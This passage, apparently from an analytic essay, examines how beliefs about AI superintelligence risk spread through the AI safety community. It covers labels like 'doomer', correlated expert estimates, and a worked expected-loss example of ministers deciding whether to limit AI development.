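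Each label obscures a claim that someone could examine. In a commentary that used the word "hyped", the Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that scientists deserved the credit for recent discoveries attributed to AI, because they had put old problems into a form that AI could handle. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but became much harder to defend in mathematics three years later. When LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction, he is claiming that no all-powerful system will appear suddenly. "Doomer" is even less informative, because it covers both Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and people who put it at 10 percent and want more safety research.

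People who use a label as boundary work may still be right. Gieryn also describes how anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept out phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The anatomists were protecting their profession, but they were right about phrenology.

### The AI safety community

Ideas about superintelligence also spread through a particular community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024) examines four kinds of activity in it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. The paper concludes that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

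They describe a typical path in which a computer science student who wants to do good joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people discuss the future of AI. The student then takes a job at an AI company and at night reads safety papers from the same forums. Each step brings in new members and produces research, forecasts or arguments that attract more. A fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX helped by giving large grants to such projects in 2022, and the community survived the exchange's collapse later that year.

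According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that close networks and shared jargon give a small group a lot of influence over policy, but that heavy reliance on trust and reputation could leave everyone holding the same ideas. Safety researchers share some of this concern. David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, told Transformer that until recently most academics had considered the community "very fringe". Its researchers responded by building their own training programmes, funders and forums, which let them publish quickly but meant that fewer outsiders checked their work.

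A community like this can make a belief look better supported than it is. If the errors in *n* people's estimates have a correlation of *ρ* with each other because they read the same forums, their average is only as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent people. When *ρ* is 0.5, the average of 25 estimates is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones (25/13). *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, October 2026) describes a Berkeley gathering of a few hundred lab staff, safety researchers, funders and politicians. Most people Pariser talked to there seemed to accept that, unless something changed, AI would begin taking over AI research within three to six months. They may be right, but because they read the same things and talk to each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

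The same applies to sceptics. Participants in the interview study said that colleagues at similar institutions tended to think alike. Universities also have their own jargon, funders and reputations. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only the safety community, so their work can't show that this community is more uniform than academic computer science.

Ahmed also takes a side. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that many researchers consider work in this area pseudoscientific and that institutions had quickly fallen for "this hype", which is boundary work too. Her study explains well how the belief spread from a few forums to governments, but that doesn't settle whether the belief is true, since the same methods could describe how people came to accept climate change.

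### How much evidence is enough?

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same knowledge, employer and friends. Field draws on the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. People with an engineering approach start from faults in existing systems, including small ones that seem likely to grow. People with a philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems, using thought experiments about things no present system could do. The first group wants to measure an effect before acting on it, while the second argues that some effects may become measurable only when it is too late to act.

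One of Field's respondents complained that the passage they had read contained "no evidence", and another said that nobody with a scientific mind would extrapolate from a graph. Both objections apply reasonable standards for publishing a result. But governments often have to decide before the evidence would satisfy a reviewer, and then the consequences of being wrong matter as well as how likely a claim is to be true.

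Suppose two ministers agree that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that strict limits on development would halve that chance. Both count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. Without limits, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50. With limits, it falls to 25, plus any losses the limits cause. The first minister puts the losses from slower science and reduced income at 10, for a total of 35, and supports the limits. The second cares more about delayed medicines and puts the losses at 40, for a total of 65, and opposes the limits.

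They could also disagree about whether the limits would work. If rival countries carry on anyway, limits might remove only a tenth of the danger. The expected loss would then be 45 + 10, or 55, and even the first minister would oppose them. Scott Bessent's objection that China won't pause is mostly about how much of the danger limits would remove. In general, limits are worth having if the loss they cause is less than *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* the share of the danger that the limits remove, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe.

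The same example can be used to test the argument for waiting. Suppose a clear warning will appear before any catastrophe, and the first minister can impose limits then. She would impose them only in the 5 percent of cases where the danger is real, so her expected loss is 0.05 × (500 + 10), or 25.5. That is less than the 35 from acting at once, so the engineer's advice to wait for a measurement is right. But if there is a probability *q* that the warning comes too late for limits to help, her expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × (510 + 490*q*). This exceeds 35 when *q* is above about 39 percent, and she should then act before she has the measurement.

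A person's view of *q* depends largely on how fast they expect AI to improve, so researchers who seem to be arguing about scientific standards are often disagreeing about speed. If progress is gradual, as LeCun expects, there should be time to notice trouble and respond. If automated research sets off the kind of explosion that Chan and colleagues describe, there might be little time to act on a warning.

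The calculation can be abused. If someone makes *L* large enough, by counting all the people who might ever live, even a tiny probability will justify almost any sacrifice. A sceptic can then reasonably ask where the probability came from, and whether the limits might create new dangers, such as the unchecked power that Dean Ball feared.

Cheap measures need much less agreement. In the ministers' example, a measure that costs 1 and removes a quarter of the danger is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 0.4 percent. Field makes a similar argument for public hearings with company executives, official tracking of AI's abilities, and research on how to verify a treaty. If self-improvement never runs out of control, he argues, preparing for it will have cost very little. This is a good argument for those three proposals, but not for a long halt, which could cost a great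 deal. It may also explain why nearly all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed wanted the companies to be more open, even though they disagreed about red lines and explosive growth.
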